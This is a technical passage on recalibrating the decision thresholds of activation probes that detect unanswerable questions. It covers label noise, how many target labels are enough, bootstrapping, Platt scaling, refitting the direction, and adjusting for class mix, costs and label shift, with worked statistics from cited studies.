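| The passage needs its missing title | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

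Wrong labels are most common among NQ questions marked unanswerable, probably because Slobodkin and colleagues made these by pairing questions with paragraphs that annotators hadn't marked as the answer. Such a paragraph can still contain the answer. For example, one question asks where in the body the ileum is, and its passage describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine. The direction correctly classified this question as answerable, but the evaluation counted it as a miss.

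With Llama, the NQ direction misses 20% of the questions labelled unanswerable in its own dataset. If 11 in 25 of these misses are labelling errors, about 9% of the NQ questions labelled unanswerable have an answer in the passage and are classified correctly. Because the sample is only 25 misses, the true figure could easily be 5% or 13%.

Adding these 9 points to the classifier's score would be wrong, though, because Lavi and colleagues inspected only apparent errors. Their check could find wrong labels that lowered the score, but not those that raised it. To estimate the true accuracy, they would also have to inspect some of the decisions counted as correct.

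Wrong labels can also affect recalibration, because the target's validation examples come from the same dataset as the test questions. An answerable NQ question labelled "unanswerable" tends to score low, so the corner rule lowers the threshold to classify it as unanswerable. Unanswerable questions labelled "answerable" have the opposite effect, and the two may partly cancel out.

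## Resetting the threshold with labelled target examples

Lavi and colleagues had 800 labelled validation questions from each target dataset available for recalibration. Someone applying a classifier to new data usually starts with no labels and has to pay for each one. How many labels are worth buying depends on how far the threshold has to move and how precisely the user needs to know the error rates.

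### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of the inputs that the classifier will have to judge. A sample of unusually short or easy questions can give a threshold that fails on the others.
2. Label the sample without looking at the scores, which could influence doubtful cases.
3. Set part of the sample aside as a test set. Questions about the same passage should all go into the same part, because their scores tend to be similar.
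4. Score both parts with the probe exactly as it is, using the same layer, token position, prompt and scaler.
5. Choose a threshold on the first part, with whichever rule suits the purpose.
6. Measure both recalls and both precisions at the new threshold on the test set, and give a margin of error for each.
7. Measure the frozen threshold on the same test set. If the new threshold isn't clearly better, keep the old one.

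*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) compares thresholds in this way for image classifiers that detect glaucoma, an eye disease. It takes 10% of the target images (48 to 102) and picks the threshold that maximizes Youden's index on them, as it did on the source. It then compares the old and new thresholds on the other 90%. The paper averages the results over 200 random splits. The splits aren't independent because they reuse the same images, so the paper bases its error bars only on three training runs of each model.

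If there are too few labels to set some aside for testing, cross-validation is an alternative. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) divides its labelled answers into ten parts, chooses a threshold on nine, measures it on the tenth, and repeats this for each part. The threshold differs slightly each time, so the result measures how well the method of choosing a threshold works. The final threshold can then be chosen using all the labels.

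Grouping related examples, as in step 3, can greatly change how many answers a threshold appears to let you accept. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested confidence scores for models that answer questions about medical images. It looked for thresholds that would, with 95% confidence, keep the error rate among accepted answers below 20%. Five models answered every question. For one of the scores, treating the five answers as independent seemed to allow 26.9% of all answers to be accepted, while counting each question as one observation allowed only 6.0%. On the test questions, the threshold set by treating answers as independent had an error rate of 20.9%, above the 20% limit.

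### How many labels are enough

If the false-positive rate is *r* and the test set has *n* negative examples, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(r(1 − r)/n)

At a false-positive rate of 20%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points with 50 negatives and 2 points with 400. A 95% interval would run from about 9% to 31% with 50 negatives and from 16% to 24% with 400. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels. The same formula applies to recall on the positive class, with *n* as the number of positives. If only 10% of the target questions are unanswerable, a random sample of 500 contains about 50 unanswerable questions.

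Published studies often avoid this problem by drawing fixed numbers of examples from each class, which is only possible if somebody has already labelled the data. Without existing labels, labelling the questions with the highest scores finds more positives, but it makes recall look too high because positives with low scores never enter the sample.

Finding a good threshold takes fewer labels than measuring its error rates precisely. In the two-normal example, the best threshold is halfway between the class means, and an estimate of it from *n* labelled questions per class has a standard error of 1/√(2n). That is 0.22 for ten questions per class, 0.10 for 50 and 0.035 for 400. An error of 0.22 changes the false-positive rate by about 5 points. When Lavi and colleagues moved from SQuAD 2.0 to MuSiQue, the threshold had to rise by an estimated 1.7 standard deviations, so even ten questions per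 class would probably have fixed most of the problem. Rules that count errors, such as Youden's index, need more labels because they use only the order of the scores.

Some results on real data also suggest that few labels are enough. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) tests a detector that measures how far a model's activations are from those of text that complies with a policy. On recorded runs of AI agents, the original threshold gave an F1 of 0.67. Resetting it gave the following results:

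| Labelled runs | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The table gives no spread over repeated samples, so it doesn't show how bad the result could be with an unlucky choice of two runs. The starting point may have been very poor too. If half of the runs violated a policy, flagging every run would also have given an F1 of 0.67.

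### Bootstrapping the threshold

The standard error above describes the error rate at a threshold that has already been chosen. The threshold is also uncertain, because another sample would have led to a different one. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty from the sample at hand:

1. Draw as many positives as the calibration sample contains, at random and with replacement, and do the same for the negatives. If several questions share a passage, draw whole passages instead.
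2. Apply the threshold rule to this new sample and record the result.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the recorded thresholds form an approximate interval.

If the frozen threshold lies inside the interval, the labels give little reason to move it. Applying all the recorded thresholds to the test set is also useful, because a range of recalls is easier to interpret than a range of raw scores.

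A histogram of the recorded thresholds can have several peaks, because the chosen threshold jumps between the scores in the sample. Two tall peaks mean two quite different thresholds are about equally good. With only four or five examples per class, the bootstrap is unreliable, because it reuses the same few scores and can't show what scores other examples might have had.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the threshold with the highest Youden's index ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across different styles of question for a single language model. Either the scores really shifted that much or many thresholds were about equally good within each style. Real shifts are more likely if the bootstrap intervals for these thresholds are narrow and far apart than if they are wide and overlapping.

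### When a small sample does harm

If the frozen threshold is already close to the best one, replacing it with an estimate from a few labels can make the results worse. In the two-normal example, a threshold that misses the best one by a small distance *e* lowers the average of the two recalls by about 12.1·e² percentage points. If both classes shift by *s*, the frozen threshold loses about 12.1·s² points. A new threshold from *n* labelled questions per class loses an average of 12.1/(2n) points, since its variance is 1/(2n). Recalibration therefore pays off on average if

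s > 1/√(2n)

Resetting the threshold with four labelled questions per class improves on the frozen threshold only if the shift exceeds 0.35 standard deviations. With 50 per class, the shift has to exceed 0.10. For a shift of 0.2, the frozen threshold loses about 0.5 points, while a threshold set from four questions per class loses about 1.5. For a shift of 1, the frozen threshold loses 10.3 points, and resetting it with four questions per class is a large improvement.

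Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, found that resetting the threshold raised accuracy in some settings and lowered it in others. Their probe uses a model's activations as it processes a video to predict whether the part shown so far contains the evidence needed to answer a question. They tested the probe in twelve settings and reset the threshold with eight labelled videos in each. In seven settings, accuracy at the frozen threshold was on average 23.3 points below the best possible, and the new threshold recovered 92.7% of that gap. In the other five, accuracy at the frozen threshold was already within a point of the best possible, and resetting the threshold lowered it.

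Eight videos also provide many labelled examples. On OVO-Bench, one of the benchmarks, the researchers scored 3,913 stretches of video from 42 videos, so eight videos contain roughly 750 labelled stretches. These stretches aren't independent, but they provide more information than eight separate labels would.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for a language model that detects alignment failures, tested on 31 benchmarks. Ten labelled examples were enough to get most of the improvement possible from the best threshold. However, a threshold chosen by cross-validation did worse on 10 of the benchmarks. Four of these had only 7 to 27 negative examples, and flagging everything already gave an F1 between 82% and 97%, which left little room for improvement.

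### Cut-offs, intercepts and Platt scaling

Moving the cut-off is the simplest of four possible repairs. The others refit more of the classifier:

| Repair | What it changes | Effect on the ranking | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cut-off | The threshold | None | About ten per class for a large shift, a hundred or more for a small one |
| Refit the intercept | The threshold and the probabilities | None | About the same, in a realistic class mix |
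| Platt scaling | The threshold, and how steeply the probability rises with the score | None if the slope is positive | Somewhat more, because it fits two numbers |
| Refit the direction | All the probe's weights | Can improve or damage it | Dozens when starting from the old probe, hundreds or thousands from scratch |

For a logistic-regression probe, whose threshold is −b, a new intercept is a new cut-off. In practice, the two repairs can still lead to different thresholds, because they use different criteria. Logistic regression chooses the intercept that makes the observed labels most probable. This happens when

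p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = number of positive examples in the sample

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the *n* labelled examples. If 13% of the sample is positive, the average probability after refitting must also be 13%. The result therefore depends on the class mix, while Youden's index depends only on the two error rates.

Ben-Ami and colleagues compared the two in four settings where the share of positives, the stretches that contain the evidence, was between 13% and 27%. All figures are percentages, and all except the share of positives are accuracies:

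| Benchmark | Share of positives | Frozen threshold | Youden's index, 8 videos | New intercept, 8 videos | Always "not ready" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13.1 | 13.8 | 69.6 | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| Fine-grained Action | 27.3 | 57.6 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| NExT-GQA | 19.7 | 67.4 | 65.2 | 80.1 | 80.3 |
| ActivityNet | 18.5 | 47.2 | 59.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 |

The new intercept has much higher accuracy than Youden's index, but so does always predicting "not ready". Accuracy is a poor criterion here because negatives are so common that a classifier can do well by ignoring the positives. Youden's index catches more of the positives but produces more false alarms. Ben-Ami and colleagues sensibly conclude that the new threshold mainly removes a hazard, since the probe with the old threshold had called 99.3% of the stretches on OVO-Bench ready.

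Platt scaling fits a slope as well as an intercept. In *Confidence scores for gated automation*, the curve takes the old probability p̂ as its input:

p = σ(a · ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)) + b)

Since the input is the old log-odds, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 leave the probabilities unchanged. A class-mean direction gives no probabilities, so the projection onto it can replace the log-odds as the input.

In the two-normal example with equal classes, the log-odds that a question with score *x* is unanswerable are 2*x* − 2. If both classes shift up by 1, the correct log-odds become 2*x* − 4, so the classifier needs only a new intercept. If every score doubles instead, the correct log-odds become *x* − 2, so the slope changes too. Refitting only the intercept would give 2*x* − 4, which correctly puts the 50% threshold at 2 but gives a question with a score of 3 a probability of 88% instead of 73%. The wrong slope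 therefore distorts the probabilities, but here it doesn't change decisions at the 50% threshold.

Platt scaling normally preserves the ranking, but in a very small sample the fitted slope can be negative by chance, which reverses the ranking. Checking the slope's sign before using the curve catches this.

Platt scaling doesn't change any decisions if the cut-off is set by rank. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), one rule sets the cut-off so that a model accepts 80% of its answers on undisturbed images. Under this rule, Platt scaling changed no decisions in any of the 88 combinations of model and data source. It did change decisions under a fixed probability cut-off of 0.9, and on one source the error rate among accepted answers fell from 7.9% to 5.4%.

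Platt scaling also seems safer than isotonic regression when labels are scarce. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness*, the average calibration error fell from 0.341 for the raw probabilities to 0.135 after Platt scaling, but only to 0.234 after isotonic regression. The paper suggests that isotonic regression overfitted the small sample, which is plausible because its step function can fit chance differences between a few examples.

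### Refitting the direction

If a probe ranks the target examples poorly, the labels are better used to train a new direction than to reset the threshold, because moving the threshold does not change the AUROC. Ben-Ami and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.748 on OVO-Bench, while a probe trained on OVO-Bench itself reached 0.832.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect situations where a mistake could do serious harm. They then continued the training with labelled examples from the target datasets. As few as 32 examples, half of them positive, raised the mean AUROC. Even with 256 target examples, starting from the synthetic data worked better than training on the target examples alone.

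Changing the direction also changes the scores, so the old threshold no longer applies, and the labels are needed both to find the new direction and to set a new threshold. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested whether this is worthwhile by comparing two methods. The first used all the available labels to set the threshold of an existing probe. The second used half of them to train a new probe and the other half to set its threshold. As before, they counted how many answers each method could accept with a guaranteed error rate of at most 20%.

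With 1,000 labelled questions from the SLAKE dataset and one threshold for all five models, the existing probe could accept 6.8% of the answers, and a new probe trained on the first half of the labels could accept 37.6%. Using that half for Platt scaling instead of training gave 15.0%. Platt scaling doesn't change the ranking of any one model's answers, but it could help here because it puts the five models' scores on a common scale.

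For a single model, the threshold alone was sometimes the better investment. With 500 labels, the existing probe for the model Qwen3-VL-8B could accept 48.7% of answers, compared with 5.1% for the new one. Across ten combinations of model and probe, the results depended on the number of labels:

| Labelled questions | Threshold alone accepts more | New probe accepts more |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
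| 250 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 500 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the remaining cases, neither did better, often because neither could guarantee anything. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the new probes from scratch, so they didn't use what the old probes had learned from 20,000 labelled questions about everyday photographs. McKenzie and colleagues' results suggest that training the old probe further would need fewer labels, although the two studies concern very different tasks.

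The passages used to train an answerability probe also affect how much recalibration can achieve. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained one set of probes on unanswerable questions with their original passages, and another on the same questions with the passages deleted. They then applied Platt scaling to both sets, using the same labelled examples with passages. On SQuAD 2.0, the probes trained with passages had an AUROC of 0.947 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.934 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.923 and 0.904 for those trained without them. Deleting a passage is a simple way to make an unanswerable question, but the probe then learns an easier distinction than the one it will have to make, and calibration can't correct that.

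### Errors that flatter the results

The most common error is to choose a threshold on the test set and report its accuracy on the same examples, which makes even a useless classifier look informative. If the scores are pure noise and the test set has *n* examples of each class, the expected average of the two recalls at the best threshold is 61.7% for *n* = 10, 55.8% for *n* = 50 and 51.4% for *n* = 1,000, although the true figure is always 50%.

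The same luck makes thresholds miss their target error rates. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried the simplest method, which is to take the most permissive threshold whose error rate on the calibration labels is at most 20%. The error rate on the test questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. A threshold that only just meets its target on the calibration sample has about an even chance of missing it on new data.

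Choosing the threshold on a large test set raises the measured accuracy only slightly by luck, but it still hides any shift between the datasets. *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) is a partial example. It trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat to separate true from false statements, and tested each on 18 datasets. For two of these, which consist of separate statements, it chose the best threshold from the ROC curve of the evaluation data and reported the accuracy at that threshold. For the others, it avoided thresholds by checking whether the correct answer to a question scored higher than an incorrect one, so a shift that affects both answers equally cancels out. The study discloses both methods, and they are reasonable tests of whether a direction still separates true from false statements on new data. But they don't show how accurate each probe would have been with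 a threshold set on its own training dataset.

A fair report of transfer therefore gives the result at the frozen threshold, the result after recalibration and the number of target labels used. It can also include the accuracy at the best threshold on the test set as an upper limit.

### From no-answer thresholds to recalibrated probes

Abstention thresholds predate activation probes for answerability. When Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced SQuAD 2.0 in 2018, their baseline systems estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained if it exceeded a threshold. The researchers chose each system's threshold to maximize F1 on the development set. They reported that this worked slightly better than always choosing the most probable output, perhaps because unanswerable questions were more common in the test set than in the training set. The development and test questions came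 from the same dataset, so the threshold didn't have to transfer to a new dataset.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a question-answering system on the original SQuAD and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. Every question had an answer, but the system was supposed to abstain when its own answer was likely to be wrong. It was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so a single threshold on its confidence let too many wrong answers through.

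They trained a second classifier to predict whether an answer was correct from the system's probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. The training data were 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from another dataset that was not in the test. At 80% accuracy, the system could then answer 56.1% of questions, compared with 48.2% when it used its own confidence and 53.7% when the second classifier was trained only on SQuAD. Labels from one unfamiliar dataset therefore helped on another. These percentages are the highest coverage possible at 80% accuracy on the test data, so they measure how well the scores rank answers and don't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have reached 80%.

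Later work on answerability used the system's activations instead of its outputs, including Slobodkin and colleagues' probes in 2023 and Lavi and colleagues' recalibrated directions in 2025. Zhang and colleagues had each model answer every question in SQuAD 2.0's development set, then used a probe to decide whether a user would receive that answer or an abstention. For each model, they chose the threshold on 128 labelled answers from other articles and fixed it before the evaluation. They chose it to maximize the F1 of the final answers because earlier attempts to limit answers to unanswerable questions had also rejected many correct answers. F1 was 3.99 points higher for Qwen and 1.93 points higher for Gemma when the probes were trained with the original passages than when they were trained without passages. The probes trained with passages kept more correct answers, but also more answers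 to unanswerable questions.

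## Adjusting for the share of unanswerable questions

With the SQuAD 2.0 direction and Llama, recalibration raised precision on MuSiQue's unanswerable questions from 53.9% to 77.1%. Lavi and colleagues made half of the questions unanswerable, and both figures depend on that share. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, precision at the recalibrated threshold would be 27.2%, even if every score stayed the same.

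### Precision at a different class mix

Let *p* be the share of questions that are unanswerable, *T* the true-positive rate and *F* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* questions, pN are unanswerable and the classifier flags pNT of them. The other (1 − p)N are answerable and it flags (1 − p)NF of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

*T* and *F* each describe one class, so they don't change with the class mix as long as the scores within each class stay the same. For MuSiQue, *T* and *F* are 97.9% and 83.6% at the frozen threshold, and 76.7% and 22.8% at the recalibrated one. The table shows what happens at other class mixes (all figures are percentages):

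| Share unanswerable | Precision of flags, frozen | Precision of flags, recalibrated | Precision of non-flags, frozen | Precision of non-flags, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.9 | 77.1 | 88.7 | 76.8 |
| 25 | 28.1 | 52.9 | 95.9 | 90.9 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 27.2 | 98.6 | 96.8 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = p/(1 − p) × T/F

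A flag multiplies the odds that a question is unanswerable by T/F, which is 3.4 at the recalibrated threshold. If 10% of questions are unanswerable, the odds start at 1 to 9, so T/F must be at least 9 for at least half of the flags to be right.

With 100 unanswerable questions in 1,000, the recalibrated threshold misses 23 of them and flags 205 answerable ones, for a total of 229 errors after rounding. A system that never flagged anything would make only 100. The threshold that balanced the two error rates on a balanced benchmark is therefore worse than no classifier at all, if both errors are equally bad. (The 10% is only an illustration, since the benchmark says nothing about how often real users ask unanswerable questions.)

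Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) warn in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* that test sets with too many positives make classifiers look better than they will be in use. They also show that the class mix can change which of two classifiers has the higher F1. The same can happen with two thresholds. In the two-normal example, a threshold of 1 has a higher F1 than a threshold of 1.645 on balanced data (84.1% against 75.6%), but a lower F1 when 10% of the questions are unanswerable (51.5% against 61.2%).

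It is better to measure *T* and *F* on all the examples and put the expected share of unanswerable questions into the formula. Brabec and colleagues advise against the alternative, which is to discard unanswerable questions until the test set has a realistic class mix. To get from 1,000 questions of each class to a 10% share, a researcher would have to discard 889 unanswerable questions, and the standard error of *T* would triple from 1.3 to 4.0 points. If the expected share is uncertain, *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) recommends drawing the curve for several shares, and it plots recall against one minus precision with a separate line for each.

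Estimating a small false-positive rate takes a lot of data, because the error in estimated precision depends on the relative error in that rate. If a threshold flags 4 of 400 answerable validation questions, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%. With a recall of 37.2% and a 10% share of unanswerable questions, precision could be from 62% to 94%.

### Class mix and cost in one threshold

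The lowest-cost rule takes into account both how common unanswerable questions are and how bad each error is. Here C_FP is the cost of withholding a good answer and C_FN the cost of answering an unanswerable question. Rearranged as a condition on the likelihood ratio, the ratio of the two classes' score densities, the rule is to flag a question with score *x* when

f₁(x)/f₀(x) ≥ (1 − p)/p × C_FP/C_FN

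In the two-normal example, the class mix therefore adds one term to the threshold formula for equal classes:

t = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p) + ½ ln(C_FP/C_FN)

If both kinds of error are equally bad and 10% of questions are unanswerable, the threshold rises from 1 to 2.10. Recall falls from 84% to 46%, but precision rises from 37% to 74%, and errors per 1,000 questions fall from 159 to 70. If 1% of questions were unanswerable, the threshold would be 3.30.

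The class mix and the costs enter the formula in the same way, so they can cancel out. The table keeps the share at 10% and varies how bad it is to answer an unanswerable question, relative to withholding a good answer:

| Relative cost of answering an unanswerable question | Best threshold | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Questions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 2.90 | 18.3 | 91.7 | 2.0 |
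| 1 | 2.10 | 46.1 | 74.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 67.4 | 55.2 | 12.2 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 84.1 | 37.1 | 22.7 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 94.5 | 23.3 | 40.5 |

When 10% of questions are unanswerable and a bad answer is nine times as harmful as a needless refusal, the best threshold is the same as on balanced data with equally harmful errors. Keeping the balanced threshold at a 10% share therefore implies that harm ratio.

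Low precision doesn't prove that a threshold is too low. If missing an unanswerable question counts 30 times as much as a needless refusal, the classifier should flag 40% of all questions, even though more than three quarters of those flags are wrong. With a needless refusal counted as 1, the weighted errors then add up to 475 per 1,000 questions, compared with 1,634 at the threshold of 2.10. A low threshold is also right when unanswerable questions are common. If both errors count equally and 80% of questions are unanswerable, the best threshold is 0.31.

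On MuSiQue, if 10% of questions are unanswerable, the recalibrated threshold is better than answering everything only when a bad answer is at least 2.7 times as harmful as a needless refusal. The frozen threshold, which flags 85% of the questions, is better than the recalibrated one only when a bad answer is at least about 26 times as harmful. On the balanced benchmark, 2.9 times as harmful would be enough for the frozen threshold to be better.

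Elkan recommends measuring benefits from a fixed baseline, because this makes mistakes easier to avoid. If the baseline is a user who gets no answer, withholding an answer is worth 0, a correct answer might be worth 1, and a wrong one −3. For a model that answers every answerable question correctly, the relative cost is 3. If the model gets 10% of them wrong, withholding an answer to an answerable question loses only 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average, so the relative cost rises to 3 / 0.6 = 5. A less reliable model should therefore have a lower threshold.

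For a logistic-regression probe, a new class mix only requires a new intercept. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction, which Elkan also derives. In odds form, with *p* for the source share and p′ for the target share, it is

new odds = old odds × [p′/(1 − p′)] / [p/(1 − p)]

If half of the source questions are unanswerable but only 10% of the target questions are, the correction divides the predicted odds by 9. A probability of 90% becomes 50%, so flagging questions above 50% after the correction is the same as flagging those above 90% before it. An intercept refitted on a random sample of target questions already reflects the target's share of unanswerable questions, so correcting it again would count the change twice.

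If the class mix is unknown, one cautious option is the min-max criterion, which minimizes the expected cost under the least favourable mix. In the two-normal example with equal costs, it gives a threshold of 1, where both error rates are 15.9%, so the overall error rate is also 15.9% for any mix. However, when 10% of questions are unanswerable, this threshold produces more than twice as many errors as the best threshold for that share. If the mix and costs are known roughly, Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* compares classifiers using the outer boundary of their ROC curves, without settling on a single class mix or cost.

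### Estimating the share from unlabelled questions

The share of flagged questions is a poor estimate of the share of unanswerable ones. In the two-normal example with a threshold of 1 and a true share of 10%, the classifier flags 22.7% of questions. But if *T* and *F* are known from the source, it is possible to work backwards. The flagged share *g* must equal pT + (1 − p)F, and solving for *p* gives

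p = (g − F) / (T − F)

Here, (22.7 − 15.9)/(84.1 − 15.9) recovers the true 10%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) traces this method to 1960s epidemiology and analyses it for any number of classes, using the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each class for each true label. The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate or its probabilities are uncalibrated, so it suits a class-mean direction with only a threshold.

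The method requires that the scores within each class have the same distribution on source and target, that every class in the target also occur in the source, and that the classifier be informative. With two classes, being informative means that *T* and *F* differ. The formula divides by this difference, so a small difference magnifies any sampling error. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that similarly grows as the classifier gets worse at telling the classes apart.

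Saerens and colleagues propose a method that uses the classifier's probabilities instead of only its decisions. It is an instance of expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps:

1. Correct each target question's probability for the current estimate of the share, with the odds formula above.
2. Average the corrected probabilities and use the result as the new estimate of the share.

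The first estimate is the source share, and the steps repeat until the estimate stops changing.

An example shows both methods. Suppose that a source validation set has 350 unanswerable and 350 answerable questions, and that the classifier flags 270 of the unanswerable ones and 30 of the answerable ones. A flagged question then has a 90% probability of being unanswerable (270 of 300), and an unflagged question has a 20% probability (80 of 400). The classifier flags 200 of 1,000 unlabelled target questions.

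The confusion-matrix method uses T = 270/350 and F = 30/350, and gives p = (0.200 − 0.086)/(0.771 − 0.086) = 16.7%. The EM method starts from a share of 50%, at which the probabilities need no correction. Their average is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%. Correcting the probabilities for a share of 34% and averaging them again gives 25.6%. The next two rounds give 21.4% and 19.3%, and the estimate settles at 16.7%. At that share, a flagged question has a 64% probability of being unanswerable, and an unflagged one has a 5% probability.

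The two methods agree here because the classifier has only two possible outputs. With graded probabilities, the EM method uses more information but needs the probabilities to be accurate. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes the EM method as maximum likelihood with the classifier's outputs in place of the true probabilities. Scores from a class-mean direction would first need Platt scaling on the source dataset.

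Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on an artificial dataset, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from each class. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. When it was 90%, they estimated 85.6% and 80.9%. The confusion-matrix method's error was probably larger partly because they measured the matrix on the training examples, where a classifier usually performs better than on new data. Understating *F* raises the estimate when the true share is low. Measuring the rates on separate validation examples avoids this problem.

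Even rough estimates of the share improved accuracy. At a true share of 10%, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6% with EM and 93.1% with the confusion matrix, while using the true share would have given 94.0%. On two of three medical datasets, EM improved accuracy but still did worse than always predicting the majority class, which made up 80% of the test cases in both. Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% on the diabetes data and from 68.0% to 75.7% on the liver data.

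Correcting for a change that hasn't happened can slightly reduce accuracy, which fell by 0.1 points when the share was still 50%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend first using a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the estimated share explains the classifier's outputs on the target data significantly better than the source share. On their artificial data, the test detected every real change and gave no false alarms.

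For probes, the size of the source validation set may be the main limit. With 400 validation questions per class and 1,000 unlabelled target questions, the confusion-matrix estimate in the two-normal example has a standard error of about 3.1 points. More unlabelled questions could reduce this only to about 2.4 points, because the remaining error comes from estimating *T* and *F* on the validation set. Labelling 100 random target questions and counting the unanswerable ones gives a standard error of 3.0 points and requires no assumption about the scores.

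An error of this size has little effect on the threshold. If the true share is 10% and the estimate is 6% or 14%, the two-normal classifier makes about 72 errors per 1,000 questions instead of 70.

### How a score shift misleads the estimate

All these estimates assume that any change in the outputs comes from a change in the class mix. If every score rises for some other reason, the classifier flags more questions, and the estimated share of unanswerable questions rises too.

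Lavi and colleagues' results with Llama show how large the error can get. The true share was 50% in every dataset. Applying the confusion-matrix formula to their published recalls gives:

| Source → target | Questions flagged on the target (%) | Estimated share unanswerable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → RepLiQA | 48.8 | 52 |
| SQuAD → NQ | 58.8 | 67 |
| SQuAD → MuSiQue | 90.8 | 116 |
| MuSiQue → SQuAD | 9.5 | −26 |

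The estimate for RepLiQA is good. The two estimates involving MuSiQue are impossible, which at least shows that something is wrong. The estimate for Natural Questions is the most likely to mislead because 67% is plausible.

Acting on it would also move the threshold the wrong way. The threshold should be lower when a higher share of questions is unanswerable, but on Natural Questions the SQuAD threshold was already too low. In the two-normal example with equal classes, raising both classes' scores by 0.5 raises the best threshold to 1.5. The confusion-matrix method instead estimates that 68% of the questions are unanswerable and lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.63. This increases the error rate from 18.8% to 24.0%, whereas a threshold of 1.5 would have reduced it to 15.9%.

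Repeating the estimate at several thresholds can test the assumption that only the class mix has changed. If it holds, all the thresholds should give about the same share. In the shifted example, thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 72%, 68%, 75% and 99%, so something else must have changed. Agreement is weaker evidence, because some changes within the classes can look the same as a change in the mix. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related result that if any kind of shift is possible, no method without target labels can always recover the distribution of scores within each class. Such methods can still succeed on particular shifts.

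### Limiting the share of false flags

Instead of assigning costs to errors, a user may want to limit the share of flags that are wrong. This share is one minus precision, and statisticians call its expected value the false discovery rate. A fixed threshold can't guarantee such a limit when the class mix changes. In the two-normal example, 10% of flags are wrong at a threshold of 1.40 on balanced data, but half are wrong when only 10% of questions are unanswerable. Bringing wrong flags back down to 10% requires a threshold of about 2.79, which catches only 22% of the unanswerable questions.

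Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, studies methods that set the threshold after scoring a whole batch of target examples. The basic method compares each target score with the scores of *K* labelled negative examples from the source and computes

p-value = (1 + number of these negatives that score at least as high) / (K + 1)

A small p-value means that few negatives score as high as the example. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values in the batch and finds the largest *R* for which the R-th smallest is at most qR/m, where *q* is the permitted false discovery rate. It flags the *R* examples with the smallest p-values. Even if all *m* examples were negative, only about qR of them should have p-values that small.

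This is cautious if many target examples are positive. To gain power, a common variant divides by the total number of source examples plus one, instead of K + 1. This makes every p-value smaller and in effect uses the source's share of negatives as an estimate of the target's. If negatives are more common in the target, the actual error rate can exceed the limit. With 20% negatives in the source and 80% in the target, a nominal rate of 10% can become an actual rate close to 40% in the worst case. By the same formula, a balanced source and a target with 10% unanswerable questions would allow an actual rate of up to 18%.

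Using only the negatives avoids the problem, as long as their scores haven't changed. In a simulation with 20% negatives in the source and 80% in the target, this method found 62.8% of the positives with a false discovery rate of 4.0%. The variant found 95.4% of the positives, but with a false discovery rate of 30.4%.

The safer method needs many labelled negatives if positives are rare. With K labelled negatives, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(K + 1), so for a batch of m examples and a limit of q, the method must flag at least m/(q(K + 1)) examples or none. With 400 answerable validation questions, a batch of 2,000 and a limit of 10%, the minimum is 50 flags. If only 20 of the batch's questions are unanswerable, at least 30 of those flags must be wrong, so the method can stay within its limit only by usually flagging nothing.

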